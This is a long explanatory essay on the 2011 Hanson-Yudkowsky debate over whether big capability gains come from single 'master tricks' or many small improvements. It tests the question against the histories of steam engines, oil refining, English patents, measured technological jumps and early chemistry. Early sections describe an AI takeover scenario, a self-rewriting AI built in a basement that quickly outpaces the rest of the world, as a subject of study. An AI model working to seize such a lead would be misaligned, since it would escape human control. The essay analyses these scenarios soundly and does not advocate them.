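# Master tricks and incremental gains in the history of innovation: science, Bayesian updating and farming as test cases

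## What did Yudkowsky and Hanson disagree about?

A master trick is a core insight or method that makes a wide range of later problems much easier to solve. An incremental gain is a small improvement to something that already works. The phrase "master trick" comes from a debate on 29 June 2011 between Eliezer Yudkowsky, an artificial-intelligence theorist and co-founder of the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University. Yudkowsky held that big jumps in capability start from a master trick, after which people develop specialised skills quickly. His examples were the experimental method in science, the start of farming, and learning itself. Hanson held that nearly all innovation is the sum of many incremental gains. They were arguing about the future of AI, but much of their evidence came from history, which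 can be checked.

The two had already argued the matter at length in 2008 on Overcoming Bias, a blog they then shared. The 2011 debate lasted ninety minutes and took place before an audience at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm. Its transcript takes up about sixty pages of Hanson and Yudkowsky's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

### The motion

Yudkowsky argued for the motion that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would soon dominate a larger share of their new world than the first movers of the farming and industrial revolutions did of theirs. Hanson argued against it. First movers are those who have a new capability before others do. An "intelligence explosion" is the mathematician I. J. Good's idea that a machine smarter than its designers would also be better at designing machines, so it would build a smarter one, which would in turn build one smarter still.

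Hanson compared AI with earlier innovations. Edinburgh gained some advantage from industrializing early but did not take over the world. He thought farming spread about half by farmers moving into new territory and half by locals copying them and interbreeding with them. Only the first humans displaced nearly all their rivals. To win the argument, Yudkowsky had to show that the gains from AI would be more lopsided than those from farming.

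Yudkowsky's scenario was a "brain in a box in a basement", in which a small team adds a few deep insights to other researchers' published work and builds an AI that can rewrite itself and then outpaces everyone else. Hanson objected that this requires too much innovation from one place, since the AI starts out knowing almost nothing and within weeks has to be better than the rest of the world combined. He said the debate was really about where innovation comes from. A small team might hold all the necessary insights if capability comes in one or two large pieces, but thousands of small pieces take time to collect and leak to other teams in the meantime. Hanson gave the example of a team with thirty insights its rivals lack, whose net lead is small because the rivals have thirty others that it lacks.

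According to Kaj Sotala's summary in the same volume, Hanson put the chance of a single hand-coded AI going suddenly from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at under 1%, and Yudkowsky put it at more than 10%. The audience favored the motion 45 to 40 before the debate and opposed it 33 to 32 afterwards. Hanson made little of this in his own write-up, *Debating Yudkowsky* (2011), where he observed that contrarians usually win such debates.

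### Architecture and content

Yudkowsky and Hanson spent much of the evening discussing what makes the human brain so capable. Hanson framed their disagreement as architecture versus content. Architecture is the general structure by which a mind or system learns, and content is the facts, skills and routines that a mind or society has accumulated.

Hanson thought a mind's content mattered far more than its architecture. He predicted that few people would move to a properly designed city in the desert, even if planners had built it to fix everything wrong with New York's design, from the roads and subways to the building heights and pipes. New York is a good city because many people are there doing many specific things, and he thought a mind was good in much the same way. He would even have bet that ordinary humanity, with everything it has built up, would outcompete a group of people who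 had a better mental architecture but were left in a forest with no contact with anyone else.

Yudkowsky answered that chimpanzees have almost exactly the same brain areas as humans and have content of their own, such as knowing how to fish ants out of a nest with a branch, yet there is no branch of science in which they do better because their content is more relevant. He guessed that AI researchers were missing about ten large insights, certainly more than one and probably fewer than a hundred. Hanson said that a takeover from a basement would need a whole stock of powerful architectural discoveries, but Yudkowsky thought one or two might be enough. Near the end, Yudkowsky said that intelligence is like a car, a machine with a design and an output. Hanson thought it was like a city, where nobody can point to the one thing that makes it good.

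The line between "content" and "architecture" is not sharp, as Hanson acknowledged. He said that he would call most of what is in a head "content" where Yudkowsky might call it "architecture", and that an architecture made of a million little pieces is really content. The difference lies in the number and size of the pieces. Hanson frames the question this way in his write-up, asking how "chunky and powerful" the undiscovered insights into thinking are.

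Science is hard to classify as either content or architecture. The experimental method is content, because people learn it from other people. But it also resembles a new architecture, because a society that has it learns differently from one that does not. The history of science is therefore evidence about whether one idea can speed up learning in general, but not about whether a redesigned brain would.

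### The exchange about master tricks

The dispute takes its name from a passage of about a page in the transcript. Just before it, Yudkowsky asked why only humans rose to dominance, when there might have been twenty species, each good at something different. Hanson granted that something changed with humans, but denied that this implied vast further gains from rearranging the architecture.

Yudkowsky then argued that Hanson had to show both that a mind needs content and that there is "no master trick to learning or producing content". This reasoning is sound, because even if content were nearly all that mattered, anyone with an efficient way of producing it could still get it easily.

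His first candidate was learning, or Bayesian updating, which means revising the probability of each hypothesis in proportion to how well it predicted the evidence. He added that exact updating over every hypothesis takes more computation than is feasible, so any real learner has to approximate. His second was science. Chemists and biologists both used the experimental method, rather than each developing their own. The method tests a claim by deliberately changing one condition, holding the others fixed, and recording the result so that others can repeat it. He said specialised skills followed in a very short time compared with the record of earlier civilisations. Issawiki's short entry *Science argument* traces this reasoning to this exchange and gives no earlier instance.

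Yudkowsky then asked where in history there had been no master trick. He considered farming as a possible counterexample but rejected it, reasoning that the trick was the decision to grow plants and that skill with particular plants came later.

Hanson replied that a large literature on technical and economic innovation finds mostly small gains, and he cited locomotives, which became faster and more efficient in many little steps. Yudkowsky did not dispute this history. He expected a superintelligence to make incremental gains too, but only after some very large insights at the beginning. Hanson said that this was the very point they were debating.

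Neither man chose a good example. Hanson's improvement curve for locomotives starts after the first locomotive was built, so it doesn't show how that one came about, and both men would have expected the curve to look as it does. Yudkowsky's master trick for farming, "I'm going to grow plants", is hardly more than a name for farming. By that standard, the decision to fly would be the master trick of aviation, and every field of human activity would have one.

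Hanson's view was also less absolute than his replies on the night make it sound. Elsewhere in the debate he described innovation as usually a few good ideas followed by a great deal of detail. In 2008 he supposed that insights follow something like a power law, with many of small scope and a few of large scope, in a passage that *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on Foom* (2023) quotes. So both men believed in large ideas, but they differed over how much of the eventual gain to credit to the idea and how much to the detail.

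### Cascades and insights

Yudkowsky had used more precise terms for this three years before the debate, in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008). A cascade, as he describes it there, is a series of different improvements, each of which makes the next one feasible. It can look like a sudden jump in the historical record even though no underlying process sped up.

Yudkowsky used "insight" to mean a piece of knowledge that makes a whole range of problems easier to solve. His main example was calculus, which he called a "master key". Newton applied it to gravity, but anyone who knows it can apply it to other problems. Yudkowsky also imagined creatures that evolve the ability to add five to a number, then to add six to odd numbers, and so on. Their special cases eventually cover nearly everything they meet, so a general ability to add would no longer help them, and they never reach that insight.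 The closest thing to an insight he found in biology was the ribosome, the part of the cell that builds proteins, which could make far more kinds of protein than it was making when it first evolved. Insights also have a limit, since repeating Newton's step does not produce a calculus twice as powerful.

A master trick is an insight in this sense. Awkwardly for Yudkowsky, in 2008 he classed two of his later examples, farming and the human brain, as cascades. He thought farming mattered mainly for what it led to, above all writing. He guessed that a series of improvements, each making way for the next, had carried humans past chimpanzees, and he expressly denied that any single one had done it. In 2011 he called farming a master trick and treated the gap between chimpanzees and humans as evidence for the power of a few architectural insights. A cascade can put a first mover far ahead, but it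 consists of many steps, which is closer to Hanson's picture than to Yudkowsky's. Rapid change after some event is therefore not enough to show that a master trick was responsible.

### The other arguments

Hanson's write-up, which he posted four days after the debate, lists six reasons Yudkowsky gave for thinking that powerful architectural insights remain undiscovered. One was science, and Hanson's answer there was that science needed a large enough community rather than a different brain. The remaining five, with his replies, were these:

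| Yudkowsky's reason | Hanson's reply |
|---|---|
| People who do well on one mental task tend to do well on others, so there is a common IQ factor. | Clever people having children together could produce that correlation, as could abilities that support one another or some general resource in brain chemistry. |
| Humans make many systematic errors in reasoning. | Every mind trades accuracy for speed and cost, and it is unclear that biases do people much harm in typical real choices. |
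| Humans completely dominated chimpanzees. | Humans accumulated culture, which pays little until it passes a threshold, and chimpanzees could not copy them. |
| Chimpanzees cannot work as scientists. | Neither can people of low IQ, whom nobody supposes to lack some special architecture, and most animals will not take orders anyway. |
| Researchers who aim at general AI work on architecture and share little content. | They are a small group, and the vast majority of AI researchers collect and implement small insights. |

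The third reply is a bigger concession than it seems. If a modest difference in brains let humans accumulate culture, and culture then made nearly everything else easier, the capacity for culture looks much like a master trick. Hanson half accepted this during the debate, but he kept asking how many more things like it there could be. He doubted whether such a jump could happen again, which is compatible with one having happened before.

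Hanson also gave five reasons of his own for thinking such insights rare. The first was the innovation literature. The second was that the arrivals of humans, farming and industry each allowed the population to grow faster without immediately raising the number of people who could be supported, which suggested to him that the improvement was in how innovations spread. The other three concerned AI. Older researchers saw new architectures mostly as rearrangements of old ones. When Douglas Lenat's self-modifying program, Eurisko, stalled, he concluded that it had too little knowledge. And recent successes owed more to cheap hardware and the combining of many small contributions than to new designs. Hanson was relying on the evidence available in 2011, a year before AlexNet, the image-recognition network that most people treat as the start of the deep-learning era.

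Their particular arguments reflected a deeper disagreement about method. Yudkowsky complained in 2012 of "reference class tennis", in which each side picks the historical analogy it likes and refuses to give it up. Hanson answered in 2013 that he didn't claim any single analogy was the true one. He preferred concepts that a community of researchers had already found useful, and he thought the useful concepts for growth in broad capabilities came from economics. He wrote that dozens of factors had come and gone over the past few million years, but overall growth had suddenly and lastingly accelerated only three times, so one more new factor was unlikely to cause another such acceleration. This is a fair starting point, though three events are few and the causes of all three are disputed.

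### Whether the trick exists, and who would hold it

Partway through the evening, Yudkowsky accused Hanson of switching between two positions, that no far better learner is possible and that one is possible but many groups would reach it together. He wanted to ask separately whether the potential exists and whether it is centralised. Hanson later said the issue between them was only how local the change would be at the start, not how fast it would be.

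An audience member asked about brain emulations, which are software copies of scanned human brains. Hanson said that if emulations ran twenty times faster than people, but no team could run them more cheaply than its competitors, the whole economy would speed up without any team pulling ahead. He admitted that one team might still pull ahead, because an emulation that is almost right does not work at all. If computing happened to be cheap when the first team got one working, that team could quickly make a great many copies.

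Yudkowsky treated locality as a separate topic in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). He noted that knowledge crosses borders, so China could cheaply import what others had already worked out, and was therefore growing at about 8% a year at the time against Australia's 3%. Chimpanzees could not catch up with humans this way, because the genes behind human brains never reached them. The contrast depends less on the size of the advance than on whether those who are behind can copy it.

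Hanson later wrote that anyone who believes in the basement scenario must suppose that a very powerful set of architectural innovations exists, that no one has yet discovered it, that one team could find it first, and that the team could keep it secret for long enough. The passage comes from his 2016 book *The Age of Em* and is reproduced in Muehlhauser (2016), *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*.

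Simplicity makes that last condition harder to meet because, as someone in the 2011 audience pointed out, one key idea leaks more easily than a vast database of interlinked knowledge. Hanson replied that when only one idea counts, there is more likely to be some period in which a single team has it and the rest do not. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), the neuroscience-minded AI researcher Steven Byrnes relies on a short period of this kind. He believes there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that researchers have yet to find, and he expects that tens of thousands of groups could train such a system once the method was known. He still expects one AI to get decisively ahead, because he thinks that perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of research, and at most about two years, separate a version that looks irrelevant from one that surpasses people at everything. Byrnes places himself in a small minority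 on this.

The histories of science and farming are much better evidence about whether master tricks exist than about whether one group could keep such a trick to itself. Experimenters published their work, and farmers could watch their neighbours. Even if either history contained a perfect example of a master trick, Yudkowsky would still have to argue that one could be kept secret.

### Four tests for the historical cases

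Counting insights after the fact is hard. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on Foom* scores the two men's predictions and puts Hanson slightly ahead. It treats the choice between a few insights and many as hard to judge, but leans toward Hanson, arguing that OpenAI's language model GPT-4 improved on GPT-3 in a hundred small ways. A commenter on the same page was willing to bet that at most two concrete insights would explain the difference. If informed people can disagree that much about two recent programs, we need firmer criteria for the origins of farming. Four criteria follow from the arguments above.

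1. Was there one identifiable idea? It has to tell people what to do, in terms that one person could teach another. A name for the activity, like "growing plants", will not count.

2. Was the idea what had been missing? People may have had it for centuries with little to show for it. In that case something else was holding them back, perhaps their numbers, their instruments or the climate, and the credit belongs to whatever changed. Hanson's reply about science amounts to saying that science fails here.

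3. Did specialised progress then come fast? The comparison is with the pace in the same field before people took up the idea. Speed is necessary for Yudkowsky's claim but does not establish it, since a cascade can be fast too.

4. Did the same idea serve many domains? Calculus plainly did. A better boiler that improved only locomotives would be an invention, however valuable. It also has to be the same idea each time: if chemists and biologists were doing different things and merely calling them both "experiment", then what they shared was a word.

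## Do most technical gains come from small improvements?

Hanson's reply about locomotives was an instance of a broader claim. In Overcoming Bias' *What Will Be Fifth Meta-Innovation?*, he writes that innovation looks smooth at the largest scales because it consists mostly of many small, fairly independent lumps, and that bigger lumps are rare and move the overall curve only a little. Economists and historians have measured enough technologies to test this, but the answer depends partly on how they divide credit between an invention and the improvements that follow it.

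### Dividing the credit

Suppose a new design triples a machine's performance, and engineers then make twenty improvements that add 10% each. The twenty improvements together multiply its performance by about 6.7 (1.1^20), so the machine ends up about 20 times as good as the one it replaced.

One way to divide the credit is by logarithms, which turn gains that multiply into gains that add, so a doubling counts the same whether it comes early or late. The logarithm of 3 is about 37% of the logarithm of 20, so the design gets about 37% of the credit and the improvements get the other 63%. In raw units, the design would get only about 10%, because it added 2 units of performance, while the improvements, which started from a better machine, added about 17.

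Another way to assign credit is to imagine history without the design. If the improvements were impossible without it, the whole gain disappears, so the design gets 100% of the credit. But without the improvements, about 90% of the gain disappears, so they get about 90%. The two shares add up to 190% because most of the gain needed both.

Both sides of the debate can therefore cite the same history. Hanson can argue that twenty of the twenty-one innovations were small and together produced most of the improvement, while Yudkowsky can argue that there would have been nothing to improve without the first one.

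In *Marginal gains matter but gamechangers transform*, the economist and journalist Harford (2017) makes an argument like Yudkowsky's about Google. The company may raise its profits by testing small variations of its pages, but he credits its success to a leap in search technology in the late 1990s, and more fundamentally to the publicly funded work behind the web and the internet. However, Google would have failed without better search, the web or the internet, so this way of counting gives each of them 100% of the credit, and electricity too. It can show that an idea was necessary, but not that it was the master trick.

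Comparing gains on a logarithmic scale is the better way to test Hanson's claim about where gains come from. To test whether the idea was what had been missing, it is better to imagine history without it, though this exaggerates the idea's importance if someone else would have had it a few years later. A first mover's lead depends on how good the machine is before anyone makes the improvements. A team with only the design has a machine three times as good as its rivals', and must make the twenty improvements itself to get the rest of the gain.

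### Steam engines and oil refineries

The steam engine is a better test than Hanson's locomotives because the size of its most famous improvement has been measured. Thomas Newcomen's engine condensed steam inside the cylinder, which cooled the cylinder on every stroke and wasted fuel. James Watt's idea was to condense the steam in a separate vessel. According to The New Atlantis' *The Most Useful Man Who Ever Lived*, this effectively doubled the engine's efficiency, and Watt recalled working the whole thing out in his mind during a walk.

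A doubling equals a little more than seven successive improvements of 10%. That is a large gain for one idea, but a few years of steady refinement could match it. Watt's condenser was itself an improvement to a working machine about half a century old, so whether it counts as the big invention or as one of the refinements depends on where the history starts.

The record is fuller for oil refining. In *Invention and Innovation in the Petroleum Refining Industry*, Enos (1962) traced nine successful cracking processes from 1913 to the 1950s. Cracking splits heavy oil molecules into lighter ones that can serve as gasoline. Enos divided the history of each process into two phases. The alpha phase runs from invention to the first commercial plant, and the beta phase covers all later work to improve the process.

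He had comparable figures for four processes. William Burton developed the first at Standard Oil of Indiana. It used heat and pressure, and workers had to shut it down every day or so for cleaning. The second, Tube and Tank, could run continuously. The third, Eugene Houdry's, used a catalyst, a substance that speeds up the reaction. The fourth, Fluid Catalytic Cracking, kept a powdered catalyst suspended so that it flowed like a liquid. The table gives the labour each process needed to make enough fuel for 100,000 ton-miles of transport.

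| Process | Man-hours in the first commercial plant | Man-hours after improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Burton | 56.0 (1913) | 9.1 (1922) |
| Tube and Tank | 12.3 (1922) | 4.4 (1938) |
| Houdry | 4.7 (1938) | not available |
| Fluid | 0.8 (1942) | 0.4 (1955, with improvement still under way) |

Improvements to Burton's process cut the labour it needed to about a sixth. The first Tube and Tank plant needed more labour than the mature Burton process it replaced, although it used less fuel and capital. Houdry's first plant needed slightly more labour than a mature Tube and Tank plant but only about a third as much fuel. Enos concluded that refiners appeared to save more by improving a process than by replacing it with a better one.

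Labour per unit of output fell 140-fold over the whole period. On a logarithmic scale, the three recorded stretches of improvement account for about 72% of that fall, about 80% of the fall in fuel and about half of the fall in capital. These figures favour Hanson's view, but Enos counted more than small ideas as "improvement", including the construction of larger plants, advances borrowed from other industries and the growing skill of operators. He also chose all nine processes because they had succeeded.

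How much credit the original design of fluid cracking deserves depends heavily on whether we count the profit it added at first or the later improvements it made possible. According to *Evaluation of Improvements in Petroleum Refining Technology*, the process was no more profitable than existing ones when it appeared in 1942, and refiners realised its potential only through fifty years of improvements. The same account holds that none of those improvements equalled the genius of the original concept, and all of them depended on it.

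### Who had the idea, and for how long?

Even in an industry this well documented, the original idea is hard to identify, because a historian could date it to any of several steps. Enos called his own choices "quite arbitrary". Chemists had noticed cracking in the 1850s, and refiners used it to make kerosene from 1860. In 1889 two British chemists, James Dewar and Boverton Redwood, patented cracking under pressure, which gave a product in the gasoline range. Burton's contribution was to feed in only one fraction of the crude oil and to design suitable equipment.

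Good ideas also did not stay with one firm. Burton's patents protected his process, so other people looked for a continuous one. Three inventors had the idea in 1909 and a fourth in 1915, and four competing processes reached the market between 1920 and 1922. When Houdry's catalytic process proved valuable, a group of rival companies led by Standard Oil of New Jersey set out to invent around his patents and had Fluid cracking running within about six years.

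The leads were long enough to be very profitable. Indiana Standard made an estimated $100 million or more from Burton's process, which cost a few hundred thousand dollars to develop. But no firm took over the industry, and different companies held the later leads.

Enos also measured how long an idea took to become a product. The average was 11 years for eleven cracking inventions and 13.6 years for thirty-five other products and processes. The gap was one year for Freon refrigerants and 79 years for the fluorescent lamp. The averages are rough because he chose examples whose dates were easy to find. Even so, having the idea was often a small part of the work, and rivals usually had years to notice it.

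### Gains inside a single factory

The gains in Enos's improvement phase came from both better technique and bigger plants. Hollander (1965) separated the two in *The Sources of Increased Efficiency*. DuPont, the American chemical company, gave him free access to detailed costs, much of its investment data and its staff at several plants making rayon, an artificial fibre. The records covered thirty years. He estimated that technical change, rather than economies of scale, accounted for a very high proportion of the gain in efficiency. If refineries were similar, larger plants do not explain most of the improvement Enos observed.

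Some gains come without what people would normally call an invention. *Tweaking and the Horndal Effect* examines a plant whose output doubled in almost twelve years although production conditions changed little. (Horndal was a Swedish steelworks where productivity kept rising for years without major investment.) The plant's output rose because it had less downtime, ran more rounds of production in a given time and produced more in each round. Investment and an incentive plan explain part of the increase. Much of the rest most likely came from people continuing to experiment with the process.

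This is good evidence that small changes can add up to a doubling, the same gain Watt got from his condenser. It is weaker evidence about how much of the doubling small changes caused, since the estimate of their contribution is what remains after subtracting the other causes.

### Macroinventions and microinventions

Researchers choose case studies of industries they find interesting, so finding out whether large and small inventions behave differently in general requires grading a great many inventions. The economic historian Joel Mokyr introduced terms for the two kinds in 1990. A microinvention is a small step that improves or adapts an existing technique, while a macroinvention is "a radical new idea, without a clear precedent". Mokyr doubted that patent records from the Industrial Revolution could be used to distinguish them.

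Nuvolari, Tartari and Tranchero (2021), in *Patterns of innovation during the Industrial Revolution*, found a way to try. They graded all 13,070 patents that England granted between 1700 and 1850, using three measures:

- how often the engineering and legal literature of the time referred to the patent, according to an index that the patent official Bennet Woodcroft compiled
- how many of ten modern reference books on the history of technology mention it
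- how many of nine biographical dictionaries and similar sources mention the inventor

Each measure has faults. Woodcroft's index has one reference to John Kay's flying shuttle, which transformed weaving, and nine to a steamboat that its inventor probably never tried out. The biographical measure gives every patent by a famous inventor the same score. Nuvolari and colleagues adjusted all three measures for decade and industry, since some periods and trades attracted more writing, and then used a statistical model to extract their common factor. On the resulting index, which ranked Watt's condenser first, they treated the top 0.5% of patents, about 65 of them, as macroinventions and the rest as microinventions.

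Microinventions came in clusters and rose and fell with the economy, whereas macroinventions looked like independent random events, as Mokyr had supposed, once the researchers allowed for a changing average rate. Macroinventions also came earlier. More than half of the period's macroinventions had appeared by 1800, compared with only 16% of its microinventions.

The early arrival of the macroinventions is a more convincing result than the failure to find clustering, because moderate clustering would be hard to detect with only about 65 events over 151 years. The early arrival also fits the usual account of British growth, in which productivity accelerated from the 1820s because people had spent decades refining the great inventions of the previous century. So the radical ideas came first, as Yudkowsky would expect, but most of the economic benefit came only after they had been refined.

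Nuvolari and colleagues found that being an outsider made no clear difference to the odds that a patent was in the top 0.5%, while being an engineer roughly tripled them. This does not support the economic historian Robert Allen's suggestion that macroinventions typically came from outsiders, who could ignore an industry's habits. Inventors who had patented before tended to have better patents in general, but they were not clearly more likely to have one of the very best. The researchers concluded that luck mattered, but that people with the right skills were more likely to benefit from it.

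Their data also support one of Allen's other ideas, that macroinventions were more likely to save labour. Among patents before 1800, about 38% of macroinventions saved labour, compared with 15% of all patents, largely because about half of the macroinventions were machines.

None of this measures what share of the gain macroinventions produced. The index measures how important writers have judged an invention to be, and writers like to begin a story with a famous invention. The top group includes a gas turbine and Robert Stirling's hot-air engine, which were radically new but had little economic effect at the time. Edmund Cartwright's power loom worked but had serious defects, and weaving became much more productive only after Thomas Johnson and Richard Roberts had improved it. Their improvements rank around the 95th percentile, so they count as microinventions on this definition. The index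 also leaves out inventions that nobody patented in England, such as the spinning mule.

Part of the disagreement about macroinventions is over where an invention ends. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts pointed out that Mokyr mostly means the idea by the term, while Allen also includes the investment and experiment needed to turn it into a working prototype. Watt had his idea on a walk in May 1765 and then needed more than ten years of experiments to produce a satisfactory engine. His invention looks like a large achievement if it includes those years, but more like the start of a long series of incremental gains if it includes only the idea.

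A macroinvention also need not be a master trick. The spinning jenny was radical, but its only use was spinning. Mechanical engineering is the closest to a general capability in these patents, since it served textiles, mining and transport. Many people had built up that body of skill over a long time, so it fits Hanson's picture better than Yudkowsky's.

### Sudden jumps in measured trends

If most technical gains came from large ideas, measures of performance should sometimes jump. The research group AI Impacts searched for such jumps in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) because it wanted to know how likely a sudden leap in AI might be.

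AI Impacts measured a discontinuity in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a measure stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year, and a new device takes it to 800. The gain of 200 equals 100 years' progress at the old rate. Since five years have passed, the device is 95 years early. The researchers called a jump moderate if it was worth 10 to 100 years and large if it was worth at least 100. They called it robust if, in their judgement, the earlier trend was clear enough that no reasonable continuation of it would have reached the new point.

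Ten events produced jumps that were both large and robust. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, describes each of them.

| Event | What jumped | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | More than 1,000 |
| SS Great Eastern | Size of the largest ship | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
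| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude of a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of carrying passengers or weapons across the Atlantic | 351 for weapons |
| George Washington Bridge | Length of the longest bridge span | More than 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power for a given weight | About 7,000 |
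| First intercontinental ballistic missile, 1957 | Speed of carrying weapons across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Highest temperature at which a material conducts without resistance | 140 |

The two accounts group the events differently, but they agree on the total. Grace lists ten events with large robust jumps, five with moderate robust jumps and 48 with jumps that were not robust, which makes 63. The main page divides the same 63 into the ten and 53 others. One event can affect several trends, so the 63 events caused 88 discontinuities, 14 of them from the ten events with large robust jumps. The main page and Grace's summary both give the number of trends as 38, but her post begins by giving it as 37.

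Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, had at least one large robust jump. AI Impacts looked for trends that seemed likely to contain one, so this is not the rate for technology in general, and they describe it as at best an upper bound. Four of the ten events come from measures of speed across the Atlantic, so the ten are not independent.

On average, large robust discontinuities supplied 14% of the total progress in a trend, and 38% in trends that had at least one. These shares bear most directly on Hanson's claim, and they show that most progress came from other changes, even in a sample chosen to favour jumps. Those other changes were not all small, because they include moderate jumps and jumps that the researchers could not confirm. But Grace came away thinking that large discontinuities were more common than she had believed.

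The number of discontinuities depended heavily on the type of measure. AI Impacts found 73 of the 88 in what it called product features, such as the size of ships, which are good to have but are not the whole point of the product. Six trends came closer to measuring what a product was for, such as how much cotton a person could clean in a day. Those had only two discontinuities between them, and neither was large. A large jump in one feature is easier if the builder is willing to sacrifice others. The Great Eastern weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but it ran at a loss for years. The Paris Gun could fire a shell 25 miles up, but the shell carried a small payload and the gun could hit only a target as big as a city.

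### What caused the jumps

Few of the ten events look like the result of a master trick. Nuclear weapons come closest. Physicists had recently discovered fission, which releases far more energy than any chemical reaction, and explosives went from about twice the strength of TNT to about 4,500 times its strength in one step. Even then, the United States needed the Manhattan Project, which cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars. The superconductor belonged to a newly discovered family of materials, and the George Washington Bridge relied on a new theory of design. By contrast, the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel seems to have built the Great Eastern mainly because he thought an enormous ship would be a good idea.

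Incremental gains can also produce a jump on their own. The Wright brothers' aeroplane flew at about 30 miles an hour in 1903, not much faster than an ocean liner. Aeroplanes became faster every year, but they could not affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. John Alcock and Arthur Brown managed that in 1919 and crossed about four times as fast as the best liner, so sixteen years of improvement in speed showed up in the record at once. Grace thinks the first intercontinental missile followed the same pattern. Someone who had watched rockets improve could have predicted the jump.

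An important idea can also produce no clear jump. AI Impacts found no robust discontinuity from the printing press, penicillin or Eli Whitney's cotton gin in the measures it checked. US deaths from syphilis, for instance, were already falling fast before doctors could have used penicillin widely. Neither of the two AI trends it examined, chess and image recognition, had a jump of more than ten years' worth of progress.

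A master trick in Yudkowsky's sense need not cause a jump. He predicted that specialised progress would come quickly afterwards, so a change in the rate of progress is a better sign. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a fairly sharp change of this kind, and in fourteen of them at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. After printing began, the doubling time of book production fell from 104 years to 43. The record temperature for superconductors went from rising by 0.41 degrees a year to rising by 5.7 degrees a year. Grace warns that this was a quick observation that needs checking. The overlap between rate changes and discontinuities may also be partly circular, since a steep new trend is likely to look like a jump where it starts.

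These accelerations are the study's best evidence for Yudkowsky's view, because they show that one advance can make the next several much easier and that the effect can last for decades. But each acceleration was confined to its own field; the discovery of a new family of superconductors, for example, did not speed up progress in book production.

### The invention of a method of inventing

Economists do have a term for something broader, "the invention of a method of inventing". Zvi Griliches used it to describe hybrid corn, whose spread in the United States he studied. Breeders produce hybrid corn by fertilising plants with their own pollen for several generations, which gives weak but uniform lines, and then crossing two of those lines. The right cross grows much more vigorously than either parent. No single hybrid suited the whole country, so breeders had to repeat the work for each region,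 and farmers in Iowa had good hybrids years before farmers in Alabama.

Hybrid corn meets the tests for a master trick better than most machines do. The method was specific enough to teach, and breeders could reuse it to solve new problems. But it was a method only for breeding, and Griliches' example concerned one crop. Yudkowsky needs a method that works across fields as different as chemistry and biology.

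Hanson's version of the concept is "meta-innovation", meaning improvements in how people try new things and spread the better versions. He credits it with increases in the overall rate of innovation. Master tricks therefore fit his view better than his claim about small lumps suggests. He can hold that nearly all innovations are small and that a few changes in the process of innovation made the small ones come faster.

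A method of inventing would barely show up in most of the evidence above. Suppose a better way of running experiments had let the machine's engineers make forty improvements of 10% each in the time they took to make twenty. The improvements would then have multiplied performance by about 45 instead of 6.7. A historian who listed them would find forty small gains and no large one, and might conclude that Hanson was right, although one method had caused most of the difference. Looking at the sizes of inventions therefore cannot rule out such a master trick. Finding one requires checking whether people in several fields adopted the same method and then progressed faster than before.

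## Did chemistry and biology take over one experimental method?

Science was Yudkowsky's strongest historical example of a master trick. He regarded it as knowledge that people can pass on about how to discover things. Kaj Sotala notes in his summary in Hanson and Yudkowsky that we still know how to do science centuries later. If Yudkowsky was right about chemistry and biology, the two fields should have shared a definite method, and each should have sped up soon after adopting it.

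"The experimental method" is a name for at least five practices, and people can have some of them without the others:

- Intervention: the experimenter changes something on purpose.
- Control: the experimenter compares the result with a case that differs only in the condition under test.
- Measurement: the experimenter puts numbers on what went in and what came out.
- Public record: the experimenter describes the procedure and result plainly enough for a stranger to follow.
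- Repetition: the experimenter, or somebody else, does it again to see whether the result holds.

A cook who adds salt to a soup and tastes it has intervened, but has a control only if there is a second pot of the same soup without the extra salt.

### What chemists inherited from alchemy

In *Alchemy Tried in the Fire*, Newman and Principe reconstruct the laboratory work of George Starkey, an American alchemist who moved to London in 1650. They argue that many practices of modern chemistry come from alchemy. According to a 2003 review of the book in *American Scientist*, Starkey's notebooks follow a familiar routine of reading what others had written, making a conjecture, trying it out and drawing a conclusion. He also tested ideas he believed God had revealed to him, and they did not always work.

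Starkey also weighed everything that went into a reaction and everything that came out. He learned this from the Flemish chemist Joan Baptista van Helmont, who taught that weight is always conserved. Wilhelm Homberg, a chemist at the Paris Academy of Sciences, adopted the practice from Starkey. Antoine Lavoisier, who made it famous more than a century after Starkey used it, usually gets the credit, but Newman and Principe suggest that he took it from Homberg.

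Starkey kept clear notebooks but lacked a public record. In print, he wrote in allegories and left out steps and ingredients, so readers could not repeat his work. Discover's *Isaac Newton, World's Most Famous Alchemist* credits alchemists with repeatedly running controlled experiments, but an alchemist who repeats an experiment in private may repeat the same mistake.

Starkey's pupil Robert Boyle was much more open about his procedures, though he rarely admitted how much he owed to Starkey. Bowler and Morus (2020), in *The Chemical Revolution*, write that Boyle wanted to rid chemistry of its mysticism so that gentlemen could take part without looking like charlatans. He wrote up his experiments at length, including ones that failed. His measurements were less thorough. Notes from 29 December 1686, in Lives and Letters' *Workdiary 37 (editorial transcript)*, list an ounce of purified borax,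 an ounce of sulphuric acid and four ounces of water, but give the amount of deep red liquid that distilled over as about an ounce "by guess".

So chemists already used intervention, weighing and repetition before 1660, and they got the habit of open reporting from the wider circle of natural philosophers that included Boyle.

### Catching the gases

Chemists can't weigh all the products of a reaction if some escape as gas. In 1630 the French physician Jean Rey proposed that tin and lead gain weight when heated because air gets into the metal. He was nearly right, but he had no way to collect the air and check.

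Chemists' apparatus for collecting gases came from experiments on plants. During these experiments in the 1720s, Stephen Hales, an English clergyman, found that heating solid matter released large quantities of air. He built an apparatus that passed this air through water and caught it in an upturned jar. William Brownrigg, a doctor, developed the apparatus into the pneumatic trough, which Bowler and Morus call a key tool of chemistry for the rest of the century.

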